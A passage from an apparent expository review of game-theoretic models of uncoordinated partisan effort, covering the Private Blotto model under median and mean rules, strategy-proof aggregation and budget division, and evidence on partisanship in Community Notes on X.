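The smallest interesting case has three A agents, one B agent and two issues. The table lists every arrangement in which both issues are occupied, counting arrangements that differ only in the issues' names as one. For each arrangement, it gives an agent who would gain by moving, and the last two columns show how that agent's total cost changes.

| Harbour | Cars | Who moves | Median rule | Mean rule |
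|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A, A, A | an A agent, to the harbour | 10 to 5 | 10 to 5 |
| A, B | A, A | an A agent, to the harbour | 5 to 0 | 5 to 3.3 |
| A, A, B | A | the B agent, to cars | 20 to 15 | 16.7 to 15 |

The last move leaves the B agent and one A agent on cars and the other two A agents on the harbour. This is the middle row with the issues swapped. An A agent then follows the B agent to cars, and the B agent goes back to the harbour. Under both rules, the lone agent keeps switching issues to get away from the other three, and they keep following her, so no arrangement is stable.

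A mixed-strategy equilibrium exists, as in every game with finitely many players and choices, but Donahue and Kleinberg leave it for future work. It would describe people who choose their issues without seeing what the others have chosen, unlike the people in the chase, who can see and respond.

### When the median rule has a stable arrangement

Donahue and Kleinberg aim to say exactly which group sizes have no stable arrangement under the median rule. They call these sizes the median-critical region. Taking A as the larger group, the printed condition is

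N_a + N_b ≤ 2M, N_a > M and 1 ≤ N_b < N_a − M

This condition wrongly leaves out three against one on two issues, since 1 is not less than 3 − 2, and the paper therefore wrongly states that two issues always allow a stable arrangement. The condition also wrongly includes eight against two on five issues. In that case, it is stable for two A agents to work on each of four issues and both B agents to work on the fifth. If any agent leaves, her partner still holds the issue, and she is outnumbered two to one on any issue the other side holds.

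The condition that holds, for N_a ≥ N_b and at least as many agents as issues, is that there is no stable arrangement exactly when

N_a + N_b ≤ 2M and 1 ≤ N_b ≤ N_a − M

except when N_a + N_b = 2M and both numbers are even. This corrects the published theorem. The table compares the two conditions for small numbers of issues.

| Issues | Sizes with no stable arrangement | Sizes that meet the printed condition |
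|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 v 1 | none |
| 3 | 4 v 1, 5 v 1 | 5 v 1 |
| 4 | 5 v 1, 6 v 1, 7 v 1 | 6 v 1, 7 v 1 |
| 5 | 6 v 1, 7 v 1, 8 v 1, 9 v 1, 7 v 2 | 7 v 1, 8 v 1, 9 v 1, 8 v 2 |

For three issues, the paper's text correctly lists 4 v 1 and 5 v 1, but these cases do not follow from the paper's inequality.

To prove the instability, let the margin on an issue be the number of A agents there minus the number of B agents. The margins add up to N_a − N_b, which is at least M. Suppose some arrangement is stable.

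1. A is not tied on any issue, and is not behind by exactly one on any issue. If it were, the other M − 1 margins would still add up to at least M, so one of them would be at least two. An A agent could leave that issue without losing it, and turn the tie into a win or the narrow loss into a tie.
2. No A agent is alone on an issue. If one were, any B agent could go there and tie. Her departure would cost her group nothing, because step 1 means that she comes from an issue that B is losing anyway or one where B leads by at least two.
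3. No B agent is alone on an issue, since A would then be behind by one. So every issue has at least two agents. With at most 2M agents in all, every issue has exactly two, and they belong to the same group because there are no ties. Both groups are then even in size and there are 2M agents in total, which is the exception.

In all other cases there is a stable arrangement, and Donahue and Kleinberg's two ways of building one still work. If N_a − N_b is less than M, one or two issues get equal numbers from both groups, and each of the rest gets a single agent. An agent who leaves a tie loses half an issue and can gain at most half of another. If there are more than 2M agents, each issue goes to one group, with at least two agents on it. (If B has only one agent, she can join an issue with two or more A agents.) Nobody can then improve any result by moving alone. In the smallest example, a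 fourth A agent ends the chase, because two can then stay on each issue wherever the B agent goes.

The printed theorem fails at N_b = N_a − M because the construction meant to cover that case uses more B agents than there are, by one. The correction does not change the paper's main conclusion about the median rule. Stable arrangements fail to exist only when there are at most two agents per issue and one group is much larger than the other.

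Weighting the issues differently does not produce a stable arrangement in those cases, because every move in the proof improves one result for the agent without worsening another. The weights also don't matter with more than 2M agents, where the arrangement is stable because no agent can improve any result.

Weights do matter in between. Suppose that there are three A agents, three B agents and four equally important issues. One agent from each group works on the harbour, one from each works on cars, and the library and the dog ban have one agent each, from different groups. This is stable. But if the harbour matters slightly more than the rest, the A agent on cars does better to break the tie on the harbour, since she gives up half of a lighter issue for half of a heavier one. Donahue and Kleinberg show that no other arrangement of the six is stable. They also prove that a stable arrangement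 exists if the two heaviest issues weigh the same and no issue weighs more than twice as much as another, which holds outside the corrected region. (With unequal weights, c must also be larger to keep every issue occupied. Half the gap is multiplied by the ratio of the heaviest weight to the lightest.)

### The mean rule

Under the mean rule, every agent moves the result a little, so there are no wasted votes and no safe leads. An A agent on issue j gains by moving to issue k when

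b_k / (n_k(n_k + 1)) > b_j / (n_j(n_j − 1))

where n is the total number of agents on an issue and b is the number of B agents. She does the most good where she has many opponents and few people are working.

This pushes both groups towards an even spread. Suppose issue j has at least two more agents than issue k. One of the groups, say A, makes up at least as large a share of the agents on j as on k, so B's share is at least as large on k. Since k also has fewer people, an A agent on j will usually gain by moving there. Donahue and Kleinberg work through the remaining cases and prove that in any stable arrangement, each group's number on each issue is within one of an even share. Their proof gives slightly more, namely that the number is always the even share rounded up or down. (Both groups need at least one member. If everyone agrees, nobody has a reason to move from anywhere.)

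The theorem doesn't guarantee that a stable arrangement exists. Suppose that there are five A agents, three B agents and two issues. Rounding the even shares leaves only two arrangements to check, apart from swapping the issues:

| Harbour | Cars | Who moves | Her cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A, 1 B | 2 A, 2 B | an A agent, to cars | 7.50 to 7.33 |
| 2 A, 1 B | 3 A, 2 B | a B agent, to the harbour | 12.67 to 12.50 |

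Each move leads to the other arrangement, so the agents never stop moving. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the same thing happens on two issues whenever both groups have an odd number of members and their sizes differ by two, however large they are. The algebra works for any two unequal odd sizes. So adding people does not remove the problem under the mean rule, although it does under the median rule.

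But the incentive to keep moving shrinks quickly as the groups grow. On a scale where losing an issue completely is a loss of 10, the B agent's move reduces her loss by about 1.7 when there are three agents against one. With five against three, the moves reduce the loss by about 0.17, and with 101 against 99, the A agent's move reduces it by about 0.00001. Any slight inconvenience in changing issues would stop agents from moving, so in large groups the lack of a stable arrangement matters little in practice.

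It also results from counting people in whole numbers. If groups could divide their effort into any fractions, the only stable arrangement would be for each group to spread its effort across the issues in proportion to their weights. An extra unit of effort would then do equal good on every issue.

Unequal weights can make a stable arrangement possible or rule one out. In the example of three against one, if cars matters at most two thirds as much as the harbour, two A agents and the B agent can settle on the harbour, with the third A agent on cars. By moving to cars, the B agent would gain 5w there, where w is the weight of cars relative to the harbour, and lose 3.3 on the harbour. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that for any two group sizes and two issues, some choice of weights gives a stable arrangement. But in their computer calculations they found no simple rule for which sizes are stable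 at given weights. The unstable sizes form a regular pattern when the weights are equal, but are scattered in irregular clusters even at weights of 0.51 and 0.49. In the cases they calculated, stable arrangements stay close to proportional, and they conjecture that this is true in general.

### Misallocated effort

An arrangement can be stable and still leave most people working on the wrong thing. Donahue and Kleinberg measure this with misallocated effort, the total distance between where agents are and an even spread of each group:

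Σᵢ ( |aᵢ − N_a/M| + |bᵢ − N_b/M| )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of A and B agents on issue i. If the issues have different weights, each group's even share is replaced by its proportional one. Their example is a legislature that spends a week on the name of a bridge and a morning on a vital spending bill. Each misplaced agent counts twice, since she is a surplus on one issue and a shortage on another.

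Under the mean rule, the total is at most 2M in any stable arrangement, because each of the 2M terms is at most one. Rounding lowers this limit to M. If r of the issues have one more A agent than the others, the A terms add up to 2r(M − r)/M, which is at most M/2, and the same is true for B. The limit does not depend on the number of agents, so almost none are misplaced when there are thousands of them.

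The median rule has no such limit. Suppose 50 A agents and 48 B agents are divided over three issues like this:

| | Harbour | Cars | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| A agents | 2 | 0 | 48 |
| B agents | 0 | 2 | 46 |

Every issue has a margin of two, so no single agent can change any result for the better. The 94 people working on the library could see that almost no one is working on the other issues, but none of them would gain by switching. The misallocated effort is about 122.7. It would be 130.7 if all 98 people worked on one issue, and under the mean rule it could not exceed 3 in any stable arrangement.

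The most even spread possible is unstable under the median rule. With 17, 17 and 16 A agents facing 16 B agents on each issue, A leads by one on the harbour and on cars. One of B's agents on the harbour, where her group is already losing, can move to cars and create a tie there.

Donahue and Kleinberg state that, under the median rule, misallocated effort in the worst case is at least a quarter of the number of agents whenever there are at least twice as many agents as issues. Their proof covers only cases where the smaller group has at least 2(M − 1) members, where M is the number of issues. The smaller group can then put at least two agents on every issue but one, while the whole larger group, of size N_a, works on the last. This misallocates 2N_a(1 − 1/M), which is at least half the total number of agents. When the smaller group is tiny, the bound can fail. With eight A agents against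 one B agent on four issues, the only stable arrangement has two A agents on every issue, and its misallocated effort is 1.5, which is less than a quarter of nine.

They suggest that a platform or organiser who can choose the outcome rule may prefer the mean for this reason. The argument depends on the organiser wanting an even spread, and the measure of misallocated effort does not reflect which results the groups reach. The argument also compares the worst stable arrangements under the two rules, but the median rule has some fairly even stable arrangements too. It assumes that agents act on their true positions, which the mean rule gives them a reason to misstate.

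### More issues than agents

When there are fewer agents than issues, some issues must have no agent, and the size of c matters much more. For example, a platform has many more posts than active annotators, and a small town may have more petitions than petitioners.

Two agents with different positions always agree about whether to share an issue. If they share one, each loses half the gap between their positions, plus c for the issue that one of them could have occupied. If they separate, each loses nothing on her own issue and the whole gap on the other's. Both therefore prefer to separate if c is more than half the gap and to share if it is less. This holds whether the outcome on an issue is the median or the mean of its agents' positions, because the two are equal when there are one or two agents.

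With more agents, having one agent on each issue is stable under both rules if c is at least half the gap between the most distant positions, however many different positions there are. If the issues have different weights, the agents should take the heaviest ones, and c must be larger to stop any agent from leaving a light issue to contest a heavy one.

If c is small, the chase can return in a new form. Suppose that the median rule applies, two A agents want 0, one B agent wants 10, there are four issues, and each agent loses only 2 for every empty issue. If all three agents work on separate issues, one A agent gains by joining the B agent, since she gives up 2 to turn a defeat into a tie. The other A agent then joins them and turns the tie into a win. The B agent no longer affects the outcome there, so she leaves for an empty issue. The remaining issue needs only one A agent, so the other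 leaves for another empty issue, and all three are separate again. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that examples like this exist under the median rule for any number of agents above two, as long as there are more issues than agents. Under the mean rule, such examples need at least four agents.

With three agents, the mean rule always has a stable arrangement when the issues weigh the same, even if all three agents want different things. For two A agents and a B agent in the town, it depends on c as follows:

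| Cost of an empty issue | Stable arrangement |
|---|---|
| up to 1.7 | all three on one issue |
| 1.7 to 5 | one A agent with the B agent, the other A agent alone |
| more than 5 | all three on separate issues |

Less is known when there are more than two positions and enough agents to cover every issue. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that agents leave no issue empty if c is large enough, but their theorems about stability assume two groups. With a third position, counting the agents on each side is no longer enough. Suppose two agents at 0 and two at 10 are working on the harbour, so the median is 5. An agent at 4 can move the result to 4 by joining them, while an agent at 5 would change nothing.

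### Small groups acting together

The arrangement with 94 people on the library is stable only because everyone acts alone. Two B agents on the library could move to the harbour together and tie it, two against two, and they would lose nothing, since B is losing the library anyway. One A agent from the harbour and one from the library could also gain by moving to cars together.

In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed strong equilibrium, a much stricter test than Nash equilibrium. It requires that no group of any size can gain by changing its members' choices together. Few games have a strong equilibrium, and it is hard to see how thousands of strangers would arrange such a change. In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) propose intermediate tests that limit the size of the group. An arrangement is a k-strong equilibrium if no group of at most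 k agents can change their choices so that none of them is worse off and at least one is better off. When k is 1, this is a Nash equilibrium. Their definitions also cover agents with private information, who may plan together before they learn it.

In the town, k measures how much coordination an arrangement can withstand. We can ignore groups that mix A and B agents, because one side's gain is the other's loss. The table shows three arrangements of 50 A agents and 48 B agents under the median rule.

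| Harbour | Cars | Library | Misallocated effort | Smallest group that can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 A | 2 B | 48 A, 46 B | 122.7 | 2 |
| 17 A, 14 B | 17 A, 14 B | 16 A, 20 B | 9.3 | 3 |
| 25 A | 25 A | 48 B | 97.3 | 25 |

In the last row, 24 B agents who moved to the harbour would still be outnumbered, but 25 would tie it and leave 23 to hold the library. No arrangement of the A and B agents is stable against moves by groups of 25. If A leads on two issues and B on the third, A's leads total two more than B's. B's lead is at most 48, so the smaller of A's leads is at most 25, and 25 B agents are enough to close it. All other arrangements are unstable against groups of 24 or fewer.

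So coordination rules out some wasteful arrangements but not others. In the most robust arrangement there is no debate, because each group works only on issues where its opponents are absent. Casella and colleagues found similar equilibria in their committee, where the two sides voted on different proposals.

As k grows, the game approaches the one between two colonels, who have to randomise. Han and colleagues propose using k as a scale from fully independent agents to two colonels. They have not yet proved any theorems about Private Blotto. Their exact results concern schemes that pay workers for matching other workers' answers. In one example with 100 workers, honest answering remains stable against collusion by any group of up to 27, if the group must agree on its plan before seeing its tasks.

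There are other ways to place a side between the two extremes. *The Division of Assets in Multiagent Systems* (2021) studies how the division of a team's force among its members affects what the team can guarantee against an opponent. In the coalitional games that Paarporn and Marden mention, commanders form alliances, but each still has complete control of a force. Donahue and Kleinberg suggest allowing pairs of agents to move together, and note that this could only make stability rarer. They also suggest a contest between a commander and a crowd, in which the crowd would be at a disadvantage but might make up for it in numbers.

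### Staying at home

Private Blotto lets agents choose which issue to work on, but each must work on one, and the effort does not lower her payoff. In practice, a person may prefer to stay at home and let others do the work, which economists call free riding. Han and colleagues point out that in a large election, one voter's choice hardly affects her expected benefit because it is so unlikely to change the result.

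Suppose that acting lowers an agent's payoff by a small amount, less than 5, and that she can stay home instead. In the arrangement with 94 people on the library, each of them would go home, because one departure doesn't change the result. Under the median rule, the same is true of any group that leads by two or more. If a group leads an opposing group by only one, the losers would go home. An arrangement is therefore stable only if every issue is either tied or held by a lone agent. Nobody stays home in a stable arrangement, because anyone at home would gain by breaking a tie or challenging a lone opponent.

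With 50 A agents against 48 opponents and three issues, this leaves a 48–48 tie on one issue and a single A agent on each of the other two. Each of the 96 people in the tie is decisive and has to know it. If A had 51 members, no arrangement would be stable. A condition that depends on such exact numbers is unlikely to describe a real crowd, whose members don't know exactly how many others there are.

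The mean rule is less fragile. If acting costs 0.1, then having 25 agents from each group active on each issue is stable. Anyone who left would make the result worse for themselves by about 0.102, and anyone who joined would improve it by only about 0.098. The number of active agents does not depend on how many people share each view. With three issues, 150 people would be active whether an evenly divided town had 200 residents or 20,000.

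## Which position to state under a median and under a mean

Agents in Private Blotto choose an issue but not which position to state on it. A volunteer who writes to the newspaper about the harbour can also choose which closing time to ask for, and she may get a better result by asking for a different time from the one she wants. Whether this helps her depends on the outcome rule.

### Why honesty is safe under a median

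Suppose that an odd number of residents each declare a position on the harbour, and the median becomes the result. One resident wants 4, and if she declares 4, the result is 6. Declaring any other position below 6 leaves the result at 6, because the number of declarations on each side of 6 doesn't change. Declaring 6 or more either leaves the result at 6 or moves it further from 4. The same argument in reverse applies to a resident who wants more than the result, and a resident who wants exactly the result has nothing to gain. So no resident can get a better result by misstating her position, whatever the others declare.

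A rule with this property is strategy-proof. The argument requires single-peaked preferences, so a resident who wants 4, for example, must prefer 6 to 7. She can decide what position to state without knowing what the others want or whether they are honest.

The argument fails for an even number of positions if the median is the average of the middle two, as Donahue and Kleinberg define it. If two residents want 4 and 10 and both say so, the result is 7, but the one who wants 4 can lower it to 5 by declaring 0. Taking the lower of the two middle positions removes this incentive.

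Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified a family of such rules. Suppose a rule uses only people's ideal points, treats everyone alike, and never gives a result that everyone would want to move in the same direction. It is strategy-proof if and only if its result is the median of the n declarations and n − 1 fixed votes, positions the rule's designer sets in advance. The argument above still holds with fixed votes, because they are like extra residents who never change their minds. If all the fixed votes are at 0, the result is the lowest declaration. If half are at 0 and half at 10, the result is the ordinary median. Groups can't gain by lying together under these rules either, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes.

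Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call such rules uncompromising, because no voter can pull the result towards what she wants by stating an extreme position. They give the real example of the Iranian oil consortium, which weighted votes by shareholding. Under a 1954 procedure, each company voted for a level of annual output, and the consortium chose the highest level such that companies with at least 70% of the shares had voted for that level or more. A company that had voted for more than the chosen level could not raise it by voting for an even higher one.

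### Why a mean rewards exaggeration

Now suppose the result is the mean of the declarations, each of which must lie between 0 and 1, and three agents have ideal points of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. In the table, they first declare their ideal points, and then each in turn declares whatever brings the mean closest to hers.

| | Wants 0.2 | Wants 0.4 | Wants 0.9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
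| The first agent adjusts | **0** | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| The third agent adjusts | 0 | 0.4 | **1** | 0.47 |
| The second agent adjusts | 0 | **0.2** | 1 | 0.40 |

The last row is an equilibrium. The first agent would like a lower result but can't declare less than 0, and the third would like a higher one but can't declare more than 1. The second gets exactly the result she wants, although she had to understate her position to offset the third agent's declaration. In general, an agent who wants the result to be t should declare nt minus the sum of the others' declarations, or the nearest position the scale allows. Without limits on the scale, people who disagreed would keep exaggerating and never reach an equilibrium.

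Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, prove that if no two people share an ideal point, at most one person declares a position short of the limits in equilibrium, and that person gets the result she wants. They also point out that people who take turns adjusting their declarations can reach an equilibrium by watching what others declare, without knowing one another's ideal points.

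### Averaging as a median with fixed votes

The declared positions may be far from the true ones, but the result is easy to predict. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, prove that the averaging game has only one equilibrium result. When everyone's declaration counts equally, it is

result = median(t₁, …, tₙ, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n)

where t₁ to tₙ are the true ideal points. For the three agents, it is the median of 0.2, 1/3, 0.4, 2/3 and 0.9, which is 0.4. If the second agent wanted 0.15 instead, the median would be one of the fixed votes, 1/3. The first two agents would then declare 0 and the third would declare 1.

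The formula works because, in equilibrium, everyone who wants more than the result declares 1 and everyone who wants less declares 0. Suppose k people want more and nobody wants exactly the result, so the mean is k/n. There are then k ideal points and n − 1 − k fixed votes above k/n, and n − k ideal points and k − 1 fixed votes below it. Both sides total n − 1, so k/n is the median. A similar count covers the case where the result is somebody's ideal point.

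Strategic averaging therefore gives the same result as one of Moulin's strategy-proof rules, so an organiser could instead ask people for their ideal points and apply the formula, without giving anyone a reason to lie. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) reports a proof that, for dividing a budget between two uses, this rule is the only continuous strategy-proof one that treats everyone alike and is proportional. Proportional means that if 30% of people want 1 and the rest want 0, the result is 0.3.

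Groups can't gain by changing their declarations together either. People who want a lower result already declare 0, people who want a higher one already declare 1, and no change would benefit both sides.

Renault and Trannoy (2011) show in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* that when people in a large population exaggerate, the average of their declared positions lies between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ, where μ is the true mean. If μ is 0.5, that average is between about 0.29 and 0.71, whereas the median could be anywhere from 0 to 1. When opinion is lopsided, though, the median can be closer to the true mean than the strategic average is. Suppose 60% of people are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the other 40% want exactly 0.4. The true mean is 0.28 and the median about 0.33, but strategic averaging gives 0.4. People who want nearly 0 have little room to exaggerate downwards,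 while those who want 0.4 can declare as much as 1.

The evidence on real behaviour is mixed. French firms must pay a training tax but may choose which institutions receive it, so each firm's choice counts as a vote in a weighted average. Small firms in particular usually give the whole amount to one institution, as the theory predicts, though a single payment may also be less trouble. In the first experiment on the averaging rule, published by Carla Marchese and Marcello Montefiori in 2010, participants did not strongly misrepresent their preferences, and the results fell between those expected from honest and from strategic voting.

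### Several issues at once

If residents declare a position on every issue, the town can take the median position on each one separately. This is still strategy-proof when preferences are separable, meaning that what a resident wants on the harbour doesn't depend on what the town decides about cars. Her declaration on the harbour affects only the harbour, so the argument for a single issue applies to each one. For the three residents at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3), the result is (2, 0). A majority would prefer (1.5, 0.5), as shown earlier, but none of the three can get a better result by lying.

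Border and Jordan prove a converse for rules that choose a position whenever everyone agrees on it. If such a rule is strategy-proof for all separable preferences, the result on each issue depends only on people's ideal points on that issue, and each issue's rule is itself strategy-proof.

Li and colleagues show that means can also be treated one issue at a time when each issue has its own limits, because the equilibria are those of the separate issues put together. With scales from 0 to 10, the three residents would declare (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 9), giving a mean of about (3.3, 3). By straight-line distance all three would prefer (2.4, 2.4), but none of them can bring about such a change alone.

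When issues are linked, a voter can get a worse result by stating her true position, even under a median. Suppose three voters in a town vote separately on a night harbour and a car-free quarter. Ada would most like both, because the night harbour would bring lorries that only the car-free rule could keep out. Her second choice is neither, her third is the car-free quarter alone, and her last is the night harbour alone. Of the other two voters, one wants only the night harbour and the other wants neither. If Ada votes for both, only the night harbour passes, but if she votes against both, neither passes.

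| Ada's votes | Night harbour | Car-free quarter | Result for Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both (honest) | passes 2–1 | fails 1–2 | her last choice |
| No to the harbour, yes to car-free | fails 1–2 | fails 1–2 | her second choice |

Border and Jordan prove that on scales like those for the harbour and cars, even slight links of this kind leave dictatorship, in which one person's ideal point is always the result, as the only strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity. They explain the difficulty with two voters who each control one issue. Suppose Ada sets the harbour and Ben sets cars, and Ada wants the harbour open half a unit later for every extra unit of car-free street. She would choose 5 on the harbour if Ben chose 5 on cars. Ben wants 5 on cars but 3 on the harbour. If he declares 4.2 on cars instead, Ada's preferred harbour falls to 4.6, and the result is closer to Ben's ideal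 point by straight-line distance, so he gains by misstating his position.

Zhou (1991), in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*, reaches the same conclusion for a wider range of preferences. If people may have any continuous and convex preferences and the decision has more than one dimension, every strategy-proof rule is dictatorial.

### Issues that share one budget

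Taking the median on each issue separately fails in another way when the issues share a budget. Suppose a town must divide a fund among a pier, a library and a ferry, and each of three residents wants to split it evenly between a different pair of projects. The median share for each project is then one half, so the three medians add up to one and a half times the fund.

Rupert Freeman and colleagues proposed a solution in 2021 for people who judge a budget by adding up how far each project's share is from the share they want. Each project has n + 1 fixed votes, and the fixed votes for all projects rise together until the medians add up to 1. In a version called Independent Markets, which *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) describes, the fixed votes stay evenly spaced as they rise. With three residents, they are at 0, s, 2s and 3s. In the example, each project's median is 2s, so the process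 stops at s = 1/6 and each project gets a third.

This process is strategy-proof, although a lie can change where it stops. If the resident who wants the pier and the library asks to spend everything on the pier, the projects get 40%, 20% and 40%. Her total gap rises from 0.67 to 0.8, because the library loses more than the pier gains.

Shared budgets still force compromises. Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, report a 2025 proof that no rule can have all three of these properties:

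- It is strategy-proof.
- It never chooses a budget that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off.
- If everyone wants the whole fund to go to a single project, each project gets a share equal to its share of supporters.

Cembrano and colleagues keep the first and third properties and measure how much total benefit can be lost by requiring the third. They count a resident's benefit as the amount of money spent in the way she wants. With nine projects, a proportional rule may achieve only half of the greatest possible total benefit, and their new strategy-proof rule never does worse than that.

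Another option is to accept a limited incentive to lie. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) studies votes in which voters only say which projects they approve of. No rule for this setting is at once strategy-proof, efficient and fair. Under the Nash product rule, which maximises the product of the voters' benefits, lying can at most double a voter's benefit.

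In Becker, Fries and colleagues (2025), *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games*, each citizen controls an equal share of the money, so the final budget is an average. A citizen who wants two projects to get half each might split her share evenly, then wish she had given more to the second project because most others paid for the first. In equilibrium, nobody wishes they had split their share differently. With two projects, the median with evenly spaced fixed votes always gives an equilibrium budget without anyone having to act strategically. Cembrano and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof rule that treats all projects alike can do this for every number of projects.

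### Choosing both the issue and the position

No published model appears to have agents choose both an issue and the position they declare on it. Positions are fixed in Donahue and Kleinberg's model, and players declare a position on every issue in Li and colleagues' model. Becker and colleagues' model comes closest, since a citizen can put her whole share into one project, but she chooses only how much to give and can't argue against a project.

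Combining the averaging result with Private Blotto suggests that exaggeration would undo part of the mean rule's advantage, though this is an inference, not a published theorem. In the earlier town examples, A agents wanted 0 and B agents wanted 10, so nobody could exaggerate. Suppose instead that they want 2 and 8 on every issue, and that they choose their issues first, see who else is there, and then declare positions between 0 and 10. By Renault and Trannoy's formula, the result on an issue is 10 times B's share of the agents there, but never below 2 or above 8. A group with more than four fifths of the agents on an issue therefore gets exactly what it wants, and one more opponent may not change the result.

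This makes safe leads possible under the mean rule. An example is the arrangement with 25 A agents on the harbour, 25 on cars and all 48 B agents on the library. It is unstable with fixed positions, because a B agent who moved to the harbour would raise the result there from 2 to about 2.2 and lose nothing on the library. If positions can change, the A agents on the harbour lower their declarations and keep the result at 2. No single agent then gains by moving, and it would take seven B agents moving together to shift the result. The misallocated effort is 97.3, far above the limit of 6 that Donahue and Kleinberg prove for three issues with fixed positions.

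An even spread of both groups is still stable here too. When the numbers on each issue are nearly equal, everyone declares an extreme position, so the results are the same as if the groups really wanted 0 and 10.

This conclusion assumes that the A agents can respond to the newcomer. If they could not, she could declare 10 and raise the harbour result to about 2.3, so she would move. The waste is therefore more likely where people can see each other's declarations and revise their own. Replacing the mean with the median that uses evenly spaced fixed votes would remove the reason to exaggerate, but it would give the same results as the mean for any arrangement of agents, so the wasteful arrangement would still be stable.

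## Where uncoordinated partisans put their effort

Volunteers who add notes to other people's social media posts act much like the independent agents in Private Blotto, and so do donors and political groups that give money to election campaigns they do not run. Public records show where much of both groups' effort went.

### How a note reaches readers

Donahue and Kleinberg's leading example is Community Notes on X, which Twitter launched in early 2021 as Birdwatch. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, describe who can take part. People can join if their account is at least six months old and has a verified phone number and no recent violations of the platform's rules. New members can only rate notes, and X lets them write their own once it judges their ratings reliable.

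A note gives context for a post, usually with sources. At first only members can see it, and they rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm regularly checks whether raters who have disagreed in the past agree about the note. If enough of them find it helpful, X displays it under the post for everyone. If they agree that it is unhelpful, even members must click to see it. All other notes keep the status "needs more ratings". X stops recalculating a note's status after 14 days.

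The algorithm codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and *Community Notes by X* explains that it treats each one as a sum of four terms:

rating ≈ μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings and iᵤ is the rater's generosity. The algorithm infers a spectrum from who tends to agree with whom. The rater's place on it is fᵤ, and fₙ measures how strongly the note appeals to one end. The note's score, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their viewpoints would predict. According to the programmer Vitalik Buterin's post *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023), X displayed notes that scored above 0.40.

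To see how this differs from a mean or a median, suppose 80 raters are in group A, with fᵤ = 1, and 20 are in group B, with fᵤ = −1. All are equally generous, and μ is 0.2. The best fit then gives each note a score equal to the midpoint of the two groups' average ratings, minus 0.2. The raters see two notes. Everyone in A finds the first note helpful, and everyone in B finds it unhelpful. Three quarters of each group find the second note helpful, and the rest find it unhelpful.

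| | A's average | B's average | Mean of all ratings | Median | Score | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.30 | no |
| Second note | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.55 | yes |

The mean favours the first note and the median can't separate them. If another 1,000 members of A approved of the first note, its mean would rise to 0.98, but its score would stay at 0.30. (The real algorithm also keeps scores close to zero when a note has few ratings, and it places raters anywhere along the spectrum instead of in two camps.)

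Such a rule is called bridging. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the company's version, which also looks for agreement among contributors who normally disagree and ignores a contributor's ratings until she has submitted ten.

Under the mean or the median, a group can win an issue by sending more people there, but under bridging it also needs some of its opponents to agree. In Private Blotto, two equally strong groups produce a midpoint, whereas on X a deadlocked note stays hidden and the post looks as if nobody had worked on it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, argue that the bridging rule therefore leaves the most divisive posts with too few notes. So neither the median theorem nor the mean theorem applies directly to Community Notes, but its data can still be used to test what Private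 Blotto assumes about people.

Most notes never reach the public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes, of which X displayed 10.0% at some point. Of those, 30.2% later disappeared, leaving about 7% of the total still displayed. Nudo and colleagues' figures imply nearly the same share, with about 153,000 of 2.2 million notes displayed. They cite an average delay of more than 24 hours before a note appears, and people see most posts within about 72 hours of publication, so many readers see a post before its note appears.

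### Who annotates whom

The earliest detailed evidence on partisanship comes from Twitter's Birdwatch pilot. MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) describes a study by Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand, in which participants sought out the other side's posts to fact-check. Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's as a Republican's. Democrats rated 83.1% of other Democrats' fact-checks as helpful but only 43.3% of Republicans'. Republicans rated 87.1% of other Republicans' fact-checks as helpful but only 25.9% of Democrats'.

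People who flag tweets for partisan reasons can still be accurate. Professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the tweets that participants had flagged as misleading, and for 86% of these, at least one fact-checker agreed. Rand suggested that the two sides might usefully police each other. But the check covered only flagged tweets, so it could not show how many misleading tweets both sides had missed.

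Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied the full programme. They used English-language notes on posts from January 2023 to June 2024, and inferred the party of each post's author. Their sample contained 218,382 notes. X displayed 2.3 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', although Republicans did not noticeably outnumber Democrats among X's users. Reading notes on the paper, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, give figures that split this ratio into two nearly equal parts:

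| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.5 |
| Proposed notes that X displayed | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
| Share of all displayed notes | 69.79% | 30.21% | 2.3 |

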